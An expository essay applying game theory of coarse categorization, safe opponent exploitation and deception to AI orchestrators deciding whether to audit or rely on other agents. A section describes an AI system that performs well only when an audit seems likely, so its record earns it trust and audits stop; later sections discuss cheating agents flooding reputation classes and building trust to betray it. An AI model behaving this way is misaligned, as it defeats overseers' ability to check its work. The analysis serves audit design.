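Lumping *a* with *b* fails for a different reason. Employers then forecast *c* accurately, and *c* works at the Nash rate of 60%. But *b* always works, which puts it 50 percentage points from its own class's average and only 40 from *c*'s, so employers move *b* into *c*'s class.

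Every partition is therefore self-repelling, and the game has no clustered ABEE in which all employers use the same classes. Jehiel and Weber find another example in three versions of Matching Pennies with different stakes. They then let members of a population use different partitions, each of which must be clustered given the average behavior of the opposing population. They call the result a *clustered distributional ABEE* and prove that one always exists when there are finitely many games and actions.

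The monitoring game with global clustering has exactly one equilibrium. About 30% of employers group *c* with *a* and check it, while the other 70% group it with *b* and don't check it. Type *c* therefore faces a 30% chance of a check, which makes it indifferent between working and not working, and it works half the time. At that rate, the two partitions have the same prediction error, so no employer has a reason to switch.

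All the employers have seen the same data, yet 30% of them expect *c* to work 17% of the time and 70% expect 83%, when the true figure is 50%. Jehiel and Weber suggest this could help explain why employers hold opposite beliefs about a minority group. The employers who lump *c* with *b* also choose badly, because they don't check, whereas a fine agent that knew the true figure would. Those who lump *c* with *a* do check, but they rely on a forecast that is 33 points too low.

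The employers' threshold doesn't affect this outcome as long as it stays between one third and two thirds. If checking became cheaper and employers checked at any forecast below 65%, type *c* would work 65% of the time in the Nash equilibrium but still only 50% of the time here, because its effort has to keep employers indifferent between two ways of classifying it rather than between checking and not checking.

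With local clustering and squared differences, type *c* can work at any rate between 40% and 60%, because within that range its record stays closer to the class it is in, whichever class that is. (The formula in Jehiel and Weber's proposition puts the lower limit at 25%, but their condition for local clustering gives 40%.)

### AI systems that adapt to being checked

An AI system that works carefully only when an audit is likely would be a type *c*. Its record reflects both the system and how often it was audited, so after a period of frequent audits it looks like a system that always delivers. An orchestrator that then reclassifies it as reliable and stops auditing removes the condition that made the record good. This can happen even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone and simply responds to the current chance of an audit.

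The steady state also depends on orchestrators classifying the system differently. Copies of one model that run the same clustering on the same logs, or orchestrators that rely on a single reputation service, would probably classify it alike. They would then start and stop auditing it together, as in the repeating sequence above. Even varied orchestrators might do the same, because Jehiel and Weber show that the mixed outcome is a steady state of learning but do not show that learning leads to it.

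A third class would solve the problem in this game, since orchestrators could forecast type *c* separately and the Nash equilibrium would follow. Separate records for audited and unaudited jobs would not help, because type *c* knows only how likely an audit is and so performs equally well on both kinds of job. Such records would have helped the orchestrator that pooled audited with unaudited jobs, because its partner knew in advance when each audit would happen.

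A fixed audit rate would do better still. If the orchestrator audited *c* on 31% of jobs regardless of its forecast, *c* would put in full effort. The rule would be hard to keep, because once *c* always delivers, each individual audit looks wasteful.

### Enough observations and enough similarity

Jehiel and Weber limit the number of classes. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, instead start from the bias-variance trade-off. Their players can have any number of classes but want each to contain a minimum number of observations.

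A situation with more than the minimum amount of data gets its own class. Players merge rarer situations with others they consider similar until the class is large enough. They never merge situations they consider too different, even if this leaves a class with too little data. They choose the grouping that makes the least uniform merged class as uniform as possible.

Suppose an orchestrator aims for at least 50 jobs per class. A coding agent with 400 recorded jobs gets its own class, while three coding agents with 20 jobs each share a class. A legal-research agent with 10 jobs also gets its own class if the orchestrator treats no other agent as comparable, and the orchestrator's forecast for it is based on those 10 jobs.

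Similarity in this model is the player's prior impression, which Jehiel and Mohlin attribute to culture and psychology. In Jehiel and Weber's model, similarity comes instead from the behavior the player is trying to predict. Jehiel and Mohlin connect their rule to Mohlin's earlier work (2014) on the categories that minimize prediction error. Those categories are broader where observations are sparse or noisy, and narrower where behavior changes quickly from one case to the next.

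The two models make opposite predictions about whether enough data eliminates coarse classes. In Jehiel and Mohlin's model, if every situation comes up often enough, players put each in its own class and play a Nash equilibrium. In Jehiel and Weber's model, employers must fit three types into two classes even with unlimited data.

Data can also be scarce because of the players' own choices, since players learn little about situations they all avoid. Jehiel and Mohlin study this in a market where sellers know the quality of their goods, but buyers see the quality of a good only after someone has bought it. The used-car example fits this market if buyers choose the price. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An owner sells at any price above the car's quality, and a buyer values the car at 0.4 more than its quality. The Nash equilibrium price is 0.4.

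At that price, buyers have plenty of data on cars of quality up to 0.4. They know about better cars only from the occasional buyer who bids too much by mistake, so they group all the better cars into one class. The average quality in this class is 0.7, and buyers treat the owners of these cars as equally likely to accept a given price. A slightly higher bid therefore appears to attract cars of average quality 0.7, when it would really attract only cars just above 0.4.

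If mistaken bids are spread evenly and buyers use a single class for the better cars, the next bid is about 0.58. This gives buyers data on cars up to 0.58, but the remaining cars still look attractive, so the bid rises to 0.69. The possible gain from the last few cars then looks too small to justify the price, and buyers return to 0.4. They now have little data on better cars, and the cycle starts again. Jehiel and Mohlin prove that the price never settles in this kind of market. They note that an experiment by Fudenberg and Peysakhovich (2016) found more trade than Nash equilibrium predicts, which is consistent with prices above 0.4 but is not evidence of the cycle.

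Pooling rare situations can also make threats effective. In the chainstore game, a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, who each decide whether to enter its market. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist more than accommodating it. Reasoning backwards from the last competitor, fully rational players conclude that every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights. In one of Jehiel and Mohlin's equilibria, only the last few competitors enter, because the monopolist would fight any earlier one.

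The monopolist is willing to fight because it has little data on what happens after a fight. It pools all the rare situations in which it has fought every entry, and in most of them the next competitor stayed out. Suppose there are 20 competitors and only the last two enter. If the 18th entered by mistake, the monopolist would estimate about an 89% chance that fighting keeps the next one out, although the last two would enter regardless. The equilibrium also requires players never to pool histories in which the monopolist has backed down with histories in which it has not.

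### A measured case of coarse and fine categories

These models do not show how much accuracy coarse classes lose in practice, but a study of the card game Hanabi gives one measurement. Players cooperate to play cards in order, but they see only each other's hands and can give only a few hints about color or rank. They therefore develop conventions, such as treating a color hint as a signal to play the card. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) used only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards to calculate the probability that each played card would fail, then compared this with the actual result. The average difference, which they call the convention gap, indicates how much the players rely on unstated meaning.

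The figures below come from games between copies of AI agents at level 5, the highest level. Agents at the first level learn to read hints literally, and those at later levels can read more into them. Fukushima and Puphal sorted about 124,000 plays in two ways. The first used five situations they had defined by hand, such as "played immediately after a color hint" and "hinted earlier". The second started from six features of each play, including the partner's last action and the card's hint history. Every combination of features with at least 139 plays became a category, and they merged rarer combinations step by step, which produced 105 categories in total.

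They built the categories on half of the games and tested them on the other half, so that having more categories could not improve the score merely by fitting noise. The five situations explained 0.215 of the variance in the difference between predicted and actual results, and the 105 categories explained 0.570. But a decision tree with four levels of yes-or-no questions, and therefore at most 16 groups, explained 0.571. Most of the improvement therefore came from drawing the right distinctions. The tree first split cards by whether they had received only color hints, a distinction missing from the hand-made situations.

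In the "hinted earlier" situation, the convention gap averaged 6.4 percentage points, but it was 62.2 points for cards that had received only a color hint and that the player had held for a while before playing.

The minimum of 139 plays per category reflects a bias-variance trade-off of the kind Jehiel and Mohlin describe. That many plays are needed to estimate a category's average to within 5 points. Estimating it to within 3 points would have required 386 plays, and too many plays would then have ended up in merged categories.

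Fukushima and Puphal did the sorting themselves, so their study measures what an observer loses by using coarse categories. It does not test whether the agents use them. The categories also describe situations rather than partners, but failure rates depended on the partner. When level-5 agents played a card immediately after a color hint, they failed 0.8% of the time with a copy of themselves and 13.3% of the time when the hint came from a level-1 agent. An agent that sorted its experience by situation alone would average these two rates together.

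The categories explained human play less well. A tree fitted to the agents' games explained 28% of the variance in human play, compared with 39% for a tree fitted to human games and 12% for the five hand-made situations.

In one experiment, a class average changed because the class's membership changed. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a color hint, without retraining them. The agents mostly played the card a turn later. The "hinted earlier" situation grew from 34% to 66% of plays, and the gap for that situation rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. A forecaster relying on the old average would have been wrong even though the agents still attached the same meaning to the hint.

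### What happens to rarely met systems

Fryer and Jackson's model lumps rare types together because errors about them add little to the total error. In their example, an employer has met 90 white and 10 black workers, and half of each group is highly skilled. The employer can see both race and skill but has only three categories. Fryer and Jackson measure error as the sum of each worker's distance from their category's average. The total is 5 if the employer separates white workers by skill and lumps all black workers together, and 9 if the employer lumps all low-skilled workers together and separates the high-skilled by race. The employer therefore remembers the skill of white workers but not of black workers, despite disliking neither group.

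Skilled black workers then get less credit for their skill, which weakens their incentive to acquire it. The same could happen to developers of little-used AI systems. If orchestrators give every unlisted agent the same score, a developer pays the full cost of making its agent more reliable but gets almost none of the benefit. Fewer developers would then improve their agents, and the low average score would become more accurate.

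More experience doesn't necessarily refine the categories. Fryer and Jackson prove that multiplying the number of encounters with each type by the same factor leaves the best categories unchanged, so an employer who had met 9,000 white and 1,000 black workers would still group the black workers together.

A group can become harder to predict because it has become more common. Fryer and Jackson give an example, adapted here to an orchestrator that must sort AI systems into two classes by which of four tasks they fail at.

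| Systems that fail at | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50, later 90 |
| Translation only | 160 |
| Coding only | 80 |
| Coding, research and bookkeeping | 28 |

With 50 flawless systems, the best partition groups them with the systems that fail only at translation. The orchestrator's forecasts for a flawless system then have a total error of 0.76, the sum of the errors in the probability of failure over the four tasks. With 90 flawless systems, the best partition groups them with all the systems that fail at coding, and those that fail only at translation form their own class. The total error for a flawless system rises to 0.83.

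Rare options can also look better than they are. Jehiel and Mohlin describe a game in which an opponent reacts after seeing a player choose A, B or C. A always pays 2. B and C would each pay 4 against most reactions, but the opponent always answers each with the one reaction that cuts that option's payoff to 1. A player who always picks A has little data on B and C and pools them. In the pooled data, each of the two reactions occurs half the time, so B and C both appear to pay 2.5.

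Suppose the player switches to B. It soon has enough data to learn that B yields 1, but if it uses only recent records, C now shares a class with A and still appears to yield 2.5. The player moves to C, and then B looks attractive again for the same reason. It keeps switching between B and C, earning 1 instead of the 2 it could have earned by staying with A. An orchestrator could make the same mistake by leaving a dependable vendor for rarely used ones whose pooled record overstates how well any of them would do for it.

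An agent may pool a rare system with others because it has observed that system too few times. More data would then let the agent give the system its own class, and an AI agent may be able to get this data easily by querying the system. If the agent instead pools because it has too few classes, as in Fryer and Jackson's model, it needs more memory or a reason to give rare systems greater weight.

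## When class averages can be exploited in a single encounter

A class average is often wrong about the particular member an agent meets, and some members may try to profit from the error. Even so, a coarse agent earns at least its security level on average in single encounters if its class average is correct and a few other conditions hold. Other agents can still take away everything it earns above that level, even when these conditions hold.

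### What a correct average guarantees

Suppose an agent meets the members of one class in separate encounters and plays the same best response to the class average each time. The guarantee has four conditions:

- A given pair of actions pays the agent the same amount whichever member it meets.
- The average describes how the members behave now.
- The average weights each member by how often this agent meets it.
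- Each encounter is a single move, which both sides make without seeing the other's choice.

What follows is a short derivation from the definitions, not a theorem from the literature. Let *w*(*j*) be the share of the agent's encounters that are with member *j*, *σ*(*j*) the probabilities with which that member chooses each action, and *β* the class average, Σ *w*(*j*) × *σ*(*j*). Let *u*(*x*, *σ*) be the agent's expected payoff when it plays strategy *x* against behavior *σ*. An expected payoff is a sum of payoffs weighted by the opponent's probabilities, so it makes no difference whether one averages the payoffs or the probabilities:

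Σ *w*(*j*) × *u*(*x*, *σ*(*j*)) = *u*(*x*, Σ *w*(*j*) × *σ*(*j*)) = *u*(*x*, *β*).

The left side is what the agent actually earns on average from *x*, and the right side is what it expects to earn. The two are equal for every strategy, even if the forecast is wrong for every member. The agent has a strategy that guarantees its security level against any behavior, including *β*. The best response to *β* does at least as well against *β* as that strategy does, so the agent earns at least its security level on average.

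In the class where 80% always deliver and 20% always cheat, the agent earns the 0.2 per encounter it expects, even though it loses 3 to each cheat. The guaranteed amount can also be far below what a fine agent would earn. If half the members of a class always show heads in Matching Pennies and half always show tails, a coarse agent breaks even while a fine agent wins every round.

A small error in the average does little harm. If the forecast is 5 percentage points too high, the agent relies only when the true delivery rate is at least 70%, so it loses at most 0.2 per encounter. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) makes the same point about best responses in general, that a player whose model is slightly off does only slightly worse. Large losses require a large error or a failure of one of the other conditions.

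### Cheats that keep entering

The guarantee still holds when members react to the agent. Suppose a class begins with 90 systems that always deliver, and cheats can join freely. The coarse agent relies on every member, so cheats profit and more of them join. When there are 30 cheats, they make up 25% of the class and the agent only breaks even. If one more joined, the agent would decline the whole class and no cheat would profit. Entry therefore stops at about 25%, where the coarse agent earns 0 and a fine agent would earn 0.75.

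The coarse agent's earnings have fallen from 1 per encounter to 0. This is not exploitation in the strict sense, because the agent still earns its security level. Insurance against bad work would not help it for long. If insurance cut the loss from 3 to 1, the agent would rely on any class that delivered more than half the time, so cheats would keep entering until they made up half of the class and the agent again earned 0.

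Fine agents can protect coarse ones. If a cheat spends 0.3 per encounter to operate and takes 1 whenever an orchestrator relies on it, it needs at least 30% of orchestrators to rely on it to break even. In a market where only 20% are coarse, cheating is unprofitable, so the coarse orchestrators earn as much as the fine ones.

### Records that describe someone else's encounters

Suppose public records accurately show that a class delivers 80% of the time. The cheats in the class discover that one orchestrator relies on every member, so they seek it out and make up 40% of its encounters. The orchestrator still forecasts 80%. If it earns 1 when a member delivers and loses 3 when a member cheats, it averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6 per encounter, but would have earned 0 by declining.

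The average in Jehiel's definition weights each contingency by how often play reaches it. A public record weights contingencies by everyone's encounters, but the orchestrator needs them weighted by its own. If each cheat approaches the orchestrator only a third more often than each reliable system does, cheats make up 25% of its encounters and it gains nothing from relying on the systems that approach it.

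The orchestrator's own records have the right weights, but they can mislead it in another way if it does not learn every outcome. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, analyzes this problem in poker, where a player who folds does not have to show any cards. An opponent modeler who counts only the hands that end in a showdown, when the players reveal their cards, learns how the opponent plays in those hands and not how it plays overall. Guo proves that the recorded frequency of an action approaches

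true frequency × (chance of a reveal after that action ÷ overall chance of a reveal).

The formula shows how a bad class can look good in the reliance game. Suppose an orchestrator's partners deliver 60% of the time. The orchestrator recognizes every delivery but detects only three in eight of the cheats, and it doesn't record the other jobs because it cannot tell how they turned out. For every 100 jobs, it records 60 deliveries and 15 failures, a delivery rate of 80%. More data would only make it more confident in this figure. Guo shows that as the sample grows, a confidence interval around such an estimate narrows until it excludes the true value.

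To address this, Guo has the agent choose lines of play that lead to a showdown whenever the opponent does not fold. The agent then sees how often the opponent continues with each kind of hand and can work out the folds by subtraction. For example, if the opponent is dealt a strong hand on half of all deals and continues with one on 30% of all deals, it must fold one on the remaining 20%. Such lines of play can lower the agent's payoff, so Guo allows only those whose worst-case payoff stays within a chosen margin of what the agent's default strategy guarantees. In a million-hand test against an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, the method raised the gain the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692. An orchestrator could get similar information by checking a random sample of jobs thoroughly enough to detect any cheating.

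### Flooding a class with copies

An opponent can also change the average by changing who is in the class. A class with 70 reliable systems and 30 cheats delivers 70% of the time, so a coarse agent declines to rely on any of them. If the owner of the cheats adds 25 copies of a reliable system, 95 of the 125 members deliver, which raises the average to 76%. The agent then starts relying on everyone, including the 30 cheats.

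While the copies stay and the agent meets every member equally often, its average is correct, the guarantee holds, and it earns 0.04 per encounter. If the owner then withdraws the copies, the agent again meets 70 reliable systems and 30 cheats, but it still relies on all of them because its average is out of date. It loses 0.2 per encounter until it updates its records. The same happens if the copies work only for other customers.

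At a threshold of 75%, reliable systems must outnumber cheats by more than three to one, so 21 copies would have been enough. Each additional cheat would require three more copies. If the record weighted systems by number of jobs instead of equally, the owner would have to do a realistic volume of honest work.

Flooding can also shut out honest systems, and this takes fewer copies. Adding 7 cheats to a class of 80 reliable members and 20 cheats lowers the class average to 74.8%, and a coarse agent then turns away all 80 reliable members. A competitor whose own systems belong to another class could profit from this.

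### When the stakes depend on the member

The guarantee also fails if behavior and payoffs vary together. Suppose half the jobs an orchestrator hands out are large, with a gain of 1 from delivery and a loss of 3 from cheating, and half are small, with a gain of 0.1 and a loss of 0.3. Systems that take small jobs always deliver, while those that take large jobs deliver 60% of the time. The orchestrator pools them and correctly estimates an average delivery rate of 80%. The threshold for relying on a system is 75% for both job sizes, so the orchestrator relies on all of them. It earns 0.1 on each small job but loses an average of 0.6 on each large one. Its overall average is −0.25 per job because all the cheating happens on large jobs, where the losses are greatest.

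Hidden quality has the same effect. Suppose an agent buys datasets from sellers who know how good their data are. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller accepts any price above the quality of its dataset, and the dataset is worth 1.5 times its quality to the buyer. Every dataset is thus worth more to the buyer than to its seller. A buyer who ignores the link between quality and acceptance values any dataset at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It also knows that a share *b* of sellers will accept a price *b*, so it chooses *b* to maximize

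*b* × (0.75 − *b*).

To the buyer, the best price appears to be 0.375, with an expected gain of 0.375 on each purchase. But only sellers with datasets of quality below 0.375 accept. Those datasets have an average quality of 0.1875 and are worth about 0.281 to the buyer, so it loses about 0.094 per purchase. The used-car buyer makes the same mistake, which fully cursed equilibrium describes. Esponda and Pouzo mention the same kind of error in traders who do not realize that the value of a trade depends partly on its terms.

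The buyer would have lost money on average at any positive price. At any price *b* up to 1, the average quality on offer is *b*/2, which is worth 0.75*b* to the buyer, so it loses a quarter of what it pays. A fine agent would therefore buy nothing. A buyer that estimates quality from its own purchases moves towards the same result, even though it still misses the link between price and quality. It lowers its offer from 0.375 to 0.141, then to 0.053, and so on towards zero. The sellers do not need a plan to exploit anyone, since each accepts a price that is good for it.

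### When the opponent sees the choice first

The linearity argument fails when a partner sees the agent's move before acting, because the partner can respond differently to each option, so changing *x* also changes the partner's behavior. Suppose a single partner delivers on every small job and cheats on every large one, with the payoffs above. The orchestrator chooses whether to give it a small job, a large job or no job, and keeps one delivery rate for both sizes.

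Like the orchestrator that pooled audited and unaudited jobs, this one cannot settle on one option. In one steady state, it gives out three small jobs for every large one, so the delivery rate is 75% and both sizes appear to pay 0. It actually earns a total of 0.3 on the three small jobs and loses 3 on the large one, an average of −0.675 per job. This outcome is an ABEE, and the orchestrator's average is current and comes from its own encounters, yet it earns less than its security level of 0, so an ABEE does not by itself guarantee a coarse agent its security level.

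### Hedging against a wrong forecast

An agent that doubts its forecast can give up some of the gain it expects in return for a limit on its losses. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose the *restricted Nash response* for two-player zero-sum games. The agent assumes that with probability *p* its opponent plays as forecast, and that otherwise the opponent is free to respond as well as it can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that opens with a chance move only the opponent can see. The agent chooses the strategy *x* that maximizes

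*p* × *u*(*x*, *β*) + (1 − *p*) × min *u*(*x*, *y*),

where the minimum is over every strategy *y* the opponent could play. With *p* = 1 this is a best response to the forecast, and with *p* = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy.

In Matching Pennies, suppose the agent wins when the coins match and forecasts that its opponent shows heads 60% of the time. If it always shows heads, it gains an average of 0.2 per round when the forecast is right and loses 1 per round in the worst case when the forecast is wrong. If *p* is the agent's confidence in the forecast, always showing heads is worthwhile only if 0.2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be above 5/6. Below that, the agent's best strategy is to toss the coin.

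Johanson and colleagues prove that if a restricted Nash response has exploitability *ε*, no other strategy with exploitability of *ε* or less earns more against the forecast. Any such strategy has a worst-case payoff at least as high as that of the restricted response. If it also earned more against the forecast, its total in the formula would be higher, but the restricted response already has the highest total. Other researchers had earlier proposed searching directly for the best strategy within a given exploitability, but the computation was practical only for games as small as Rock-Paper-Scissors. Johanson and colleagues were able to find such strategies for two-player limit Texas Hold'em by solving the modified game.

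Their experiments also show how much a best response to class averages can lose in practice. For each of seven poker programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands, grouped hands of similar strength, and calculated how often the program took each action in each group. They then computed a best response to these frequencies and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand (a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet). A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand for four of the seven programs. Its averages cover eight opponents, including the modeled program.

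| Program modeled | Best response, against that program | Best response, average | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

Playing safely reduced winnings most against the weakest program, A60. The restricted response won only 27% as much from A60 as the best response did, but this was still six times the 93 that a near-equilibrium program won. Against S1399, the restricted response won only 5% less than the best response.

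The average of 78 overstates how well the restricted response to A60 does against other opponents, because most of it comes from playing A60 itself. Against the other seven, the restricted response won about 7 on average, while the near-equilibrium program won about 51 and the best response lost 472. The best strategy therefore depends on how often the agent expects to meet A60. If the other seven are equally common, then on these figures near-equilibrium play does best when A60 makes up less than about 8% of encounters, the restricted response does best between about 8% and 23%, and the full best response does best above that.

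Restricted responses also carried over better to similar opponents. S1239 and S1399 were produced by the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, 31 less than the best response to S1239 won. For restricted responses, the difference was only 6. An agent that puts similar opponents in one class may therefore lose less by using restricted responses.

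Johanson and colleagues then gave an adaptive player four counter-strategies to choose from during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two programs that had not been used to build these strategies, a player choosing among restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while a player choosing among best responses did poorly.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) set a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. The agent must take advantage of an opponent's mistakes while still earning, in expectation over the whole match, at least the value of the game (its equilibrium payoff). Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that this is possible if the opponent makes *gifts*, moves that do worse than necessary against one of the agent's equilibrium strategies.

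The agent keeps a running total, *k*, of what it has gained from such moves, starting from zero. In each round, one of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms plays whichever strategy with an exploitability of at most *k* earns the most against the forecast. A more cautious one plays an equilibrium strategy until *k* is at least the exploitability of a full best response. After each round, the agent adds its expected payoff to *k* and subtracts the value of the game. If it has not seen everything the opponent would have done, it assumes the worst about the rest.

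Some games, such as Matching Pennies, have no gifts. An agent that tosses its coin breaks even on average whatever its opponent does, so *k* stays at zero and the agent can never exploit an opponent who shows heads 60% of the time. If opponents could also forfeit a round and pay a penny, a forfeit would raise *k* to 1. The agent could then show heads for certain in the next round, because the most it could lose is the penny it has just won.

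The reliance game has the same difficulty. An agent that starts by declining earns 0 from every partner, so it never builds a budget. To rely on anyone, it would have to start with a budget, which means accepting the risk of finishing below its security level.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, and nobody can compute one for a game as large as no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the agent starts with. The agent can then exploit its opponent without doing worse in expectation than that strategy guarantees, but a poor starting strategy gives only a weak guarantee.

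### Checking the strategy instead of the forecast

Some methods derive their safety from the opponent model. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that considers a set of possible opponent strategies. The set contains the true strategy with high probability, and the algorithm earns more than the worst-case guarantee, also with high probability. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, studies when a model converges to the opponent's true strategy. Guo notes that recent convergence results of this kind assume that the agent sees the relevant situations and that its data can distinguish the possible strategies. Records that omit some outcomes can violate these assumptions, as with the orchestrator that detected only some of the cheats.

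In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) describe an agent whose safety does not depend on its model of the opponent. The agent proposes a restricted response, calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that complete strategy, and plays it only if the amount is within a fixed budget. The calculation uses the rules of the game and the agent's own strategy, but no data about the opponent. A wrong forecast can therefore reduce the agent's gains, but it cannot raise the expected loss above the budget. Guo proves more generally that if every strategy available to the agent has a worst-case payoff above some floor, any method of choosing among them keeps the expected payoff above that floor, even against an opponent that adapts. Someone who manipulates the agent's records could then make it choose a worse strategy, but could not push its expected payoff below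 the floor.

Li and Huang's agent is itself a coarse forecaster. In Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, it sorts situations into 12 pools by the betting round, the strength of its opponent's hand and whether the opponent faces a raise. It acts on a pooled frequency only when a confidence interval places that frequency more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows.

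Li and Huang's agent adjusts the equilibrium frequency in each situation instead of applying the pool's average to all of them. Suppose equilibrium players raise 40% of the time across a pool, and the agent is confident that its opponent raises at least 60% of the time. The agent adds the 20-point difference to the equilibrium frequency in each situation. If it forecast 60% in a situation where equilibrium players raise 80% of the time, that would imply that the opponent raises too little, when the evidence suggests that the opponent raises too much. Other coarse agents could use this correction if they have a sensible baseline for each member of a class.

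Against one opponent that deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 kept 46% of the gain from a full best response and had 6% of its exploitability. Across 24 opponents, the agent's steady-state gain was 6.2 times that of a rule that plays the equilibrium until it has enough evidence, then switches fully to exploitation. Li and Huang tested another agent that used the same model but chose at random between equilibrium play and a full best response. Its exploitability was 2.04 chips per hand, 13.6 times the budget, because it was fully exposed whenever it chose the best response. The agent that checked its strategies stayed within the budget in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang audited across three games.

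These games are small enough for the agent to calculate the worst case exactly, which it could not do in a large open market. In a bigger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the agent had enough evidence to act, so it stayed safe but gained little.

### Partners with interests of their own

In a zero-sum game, the opponent that does best for itself is also the one that does most harm to the agent. An orchestrator's partners may gain by cheating, but they may also gain by doing good work. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, treat these as separate risks. Their agent maximizes

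*w* × (payoff if the forecast is right) + (1 − *w*) × (payoff if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and pursues its own interest),

and also requires its payoff to stay within *r* of its security level whatever the opponent does. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the restricted response to games with several opponents, with a separate level of confidence in the forecast for each.

Suppose the partner in the reliance game does better by cheating, and the forecast is 80%. Relying is then worthwhile only if 0.2*w* is greater than 3(1 − *w*), which means *w* must exceed 93.75%. If the partner does better by delivering, perhaps because a marketplace removes cheats, relying is worthwhile at any *w*, and only the limit *r* restrains the agent. With *r* = 0.3, the agent can rely on a partner at most 10% of the time, since it loses 3 when the partner cheats. Relying that rarely would cut its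 loss to the cheats that sought it out from 0.6 to 0.06 per encounter, but would also cut its gain with an ordinary member of the class from 0.2 to 0.02.

Damer and Gini point out that the limit has no effect if the opponent has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent chooses, because every strategy then has the same worst case.

When cheating benefits the partner, doubt about the forecast has the same effect as a higher threshold. An agent with *w* = 90% needs a record above 83.3%, so it would decline the class with the 80% public record and avoid the cheats seeking it out. In the flooding example, the owner of the 30 cheats would need more than 80 reliable copies instead of more than 20. But the agent would also decline an ordinary class that does deliver 80% of the time, giving up 0.2 per encounter. Hedging also wouldn't fully recover what the agent loses when cheats can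 enter freely. They would stop entering at 16.7% of the class instead of 25%, and the agent would then earn about 0.33 per encounter if it kept relying on the class, while a fine agent would earn 0.83.

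## Gaining trust and then betraying it

A coarse agent with a correct class average can count on its security level in single encounters. It loses that protection when it meets the same partner repeatedly, because the partner can use early encounters to change what the agent expects later. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models how a partner can win an agent's trust and then betray it even though all the agent's averages are correct.

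### Averaging each type over all histories

A *type* is a hypothesis about an opponent's whole way of behaving, such as "always honest". In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, a coarse player can know which types exist, how common each is and how each behaves on average. It does not know how a type's behavior depends on the situation or on what has happened so far. For example, an orchestrator might know that opportunistic vendors deliver on 60% of jobs, but not that they deliver on cheap jobs and cheat on expensive ones.

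As the game goes on, the player revises its belief about the opponent's type with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have acted as the opponent did, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The player mistakenly calculates the second probability from the type's average behavior instead of the type's behavior in the current situation.

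An *analogy-based sequential equilibrium* extends the ABEE to players who learn about their opponent's type in this way. At every point in the game, each player best-responds to its forecasts and its current belief about the opponent's type. The forecasts match the type's actual average behaviour in each analogy class, and the beliefs follow from the forecasts by Bayes' rule. Ettinger and Jehiel prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium. If all players are fine agents, it is a sequential equilibrium, a standard version of Nash equilibrium for games with several stages.

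### The house sale

In Ettinger and Jehiel's main example, Mrs A wants to sell her house for more than the market price. Mr B will pay that much only if he is fairly sure that another buyer is interested, which he cannot check. Some sellers are honest, and others are opportunists who say whatever pays best. Mrs A first tells Mr B whether the house has minor defects, such as faulty heating, which would lower the price slightly. She then tells him whether there is another buyer.

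At the market price, opportunists never mention defects, since that would only cost them the discount. At a high price, they always mention defects, real or not. They claim to have another buyer at both prices. Mr B knows how often each type of seller makes each statement, but he pools high-priced sales with ordinary ones.

Suppose that half of sellers are honest, half of houses have defects, half have another buyer and 10% of sales are at a high price, all independently of one another. Mr B will pay the high price if he thinks there is at least an 80% chance of another buyer. An honest seller reports both a defect and another buyer a quarter of the time, when both exist. Opportunists do so only in the 10% of sales with a high price. When Mrs A reports both, Mr B therefore puts the probability that she is honest at

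0.5 × 0.25 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 71%.

If Mrs A is honest, there is certainly another buyer, and if she is not, the chance is 50%. Mr B puts the overall chance of another buyer at 86%, so he pays. A fine buyer would know that every opportunist makes both statements when the price is high. He would put the chance that Mrs A is honest at 20% and the chance of another buyer at 60%, and he would refuse.

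Admitting to a defect makes Mrs A look honest because opportunists rarely do it overall, although in high-priced sales they do it more often than honest sellers. The rarer high-priced sales are, the more convincing the admission becomes. The deception also harms honest sellers. If an honest seller has a house without defects and truthfully reports another buyer, Mr B puts the chance that this buyer exists at only 61% and refuses the high price.

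The trick would fail if Mr B knew even less. If he pooled honest sellers with opportunists, he would learn nothing about Mrs A from the admission. He would put the chance of another buyer at 75% and refuse. Telling types apart can therefore make a coarse agent worse off. In a bargaining game in *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), a coarse player who distinguishes the opponent's types earns 14.3 on average, but would earn 29 without distinguishing them.

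### Falling below the security level

Ettinger and Jehiel also show that deception can push a player below its security level. In their example, two players play the following zero-sum game twice. The numbers are what Row wins from Column.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 5 | 3 |
| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

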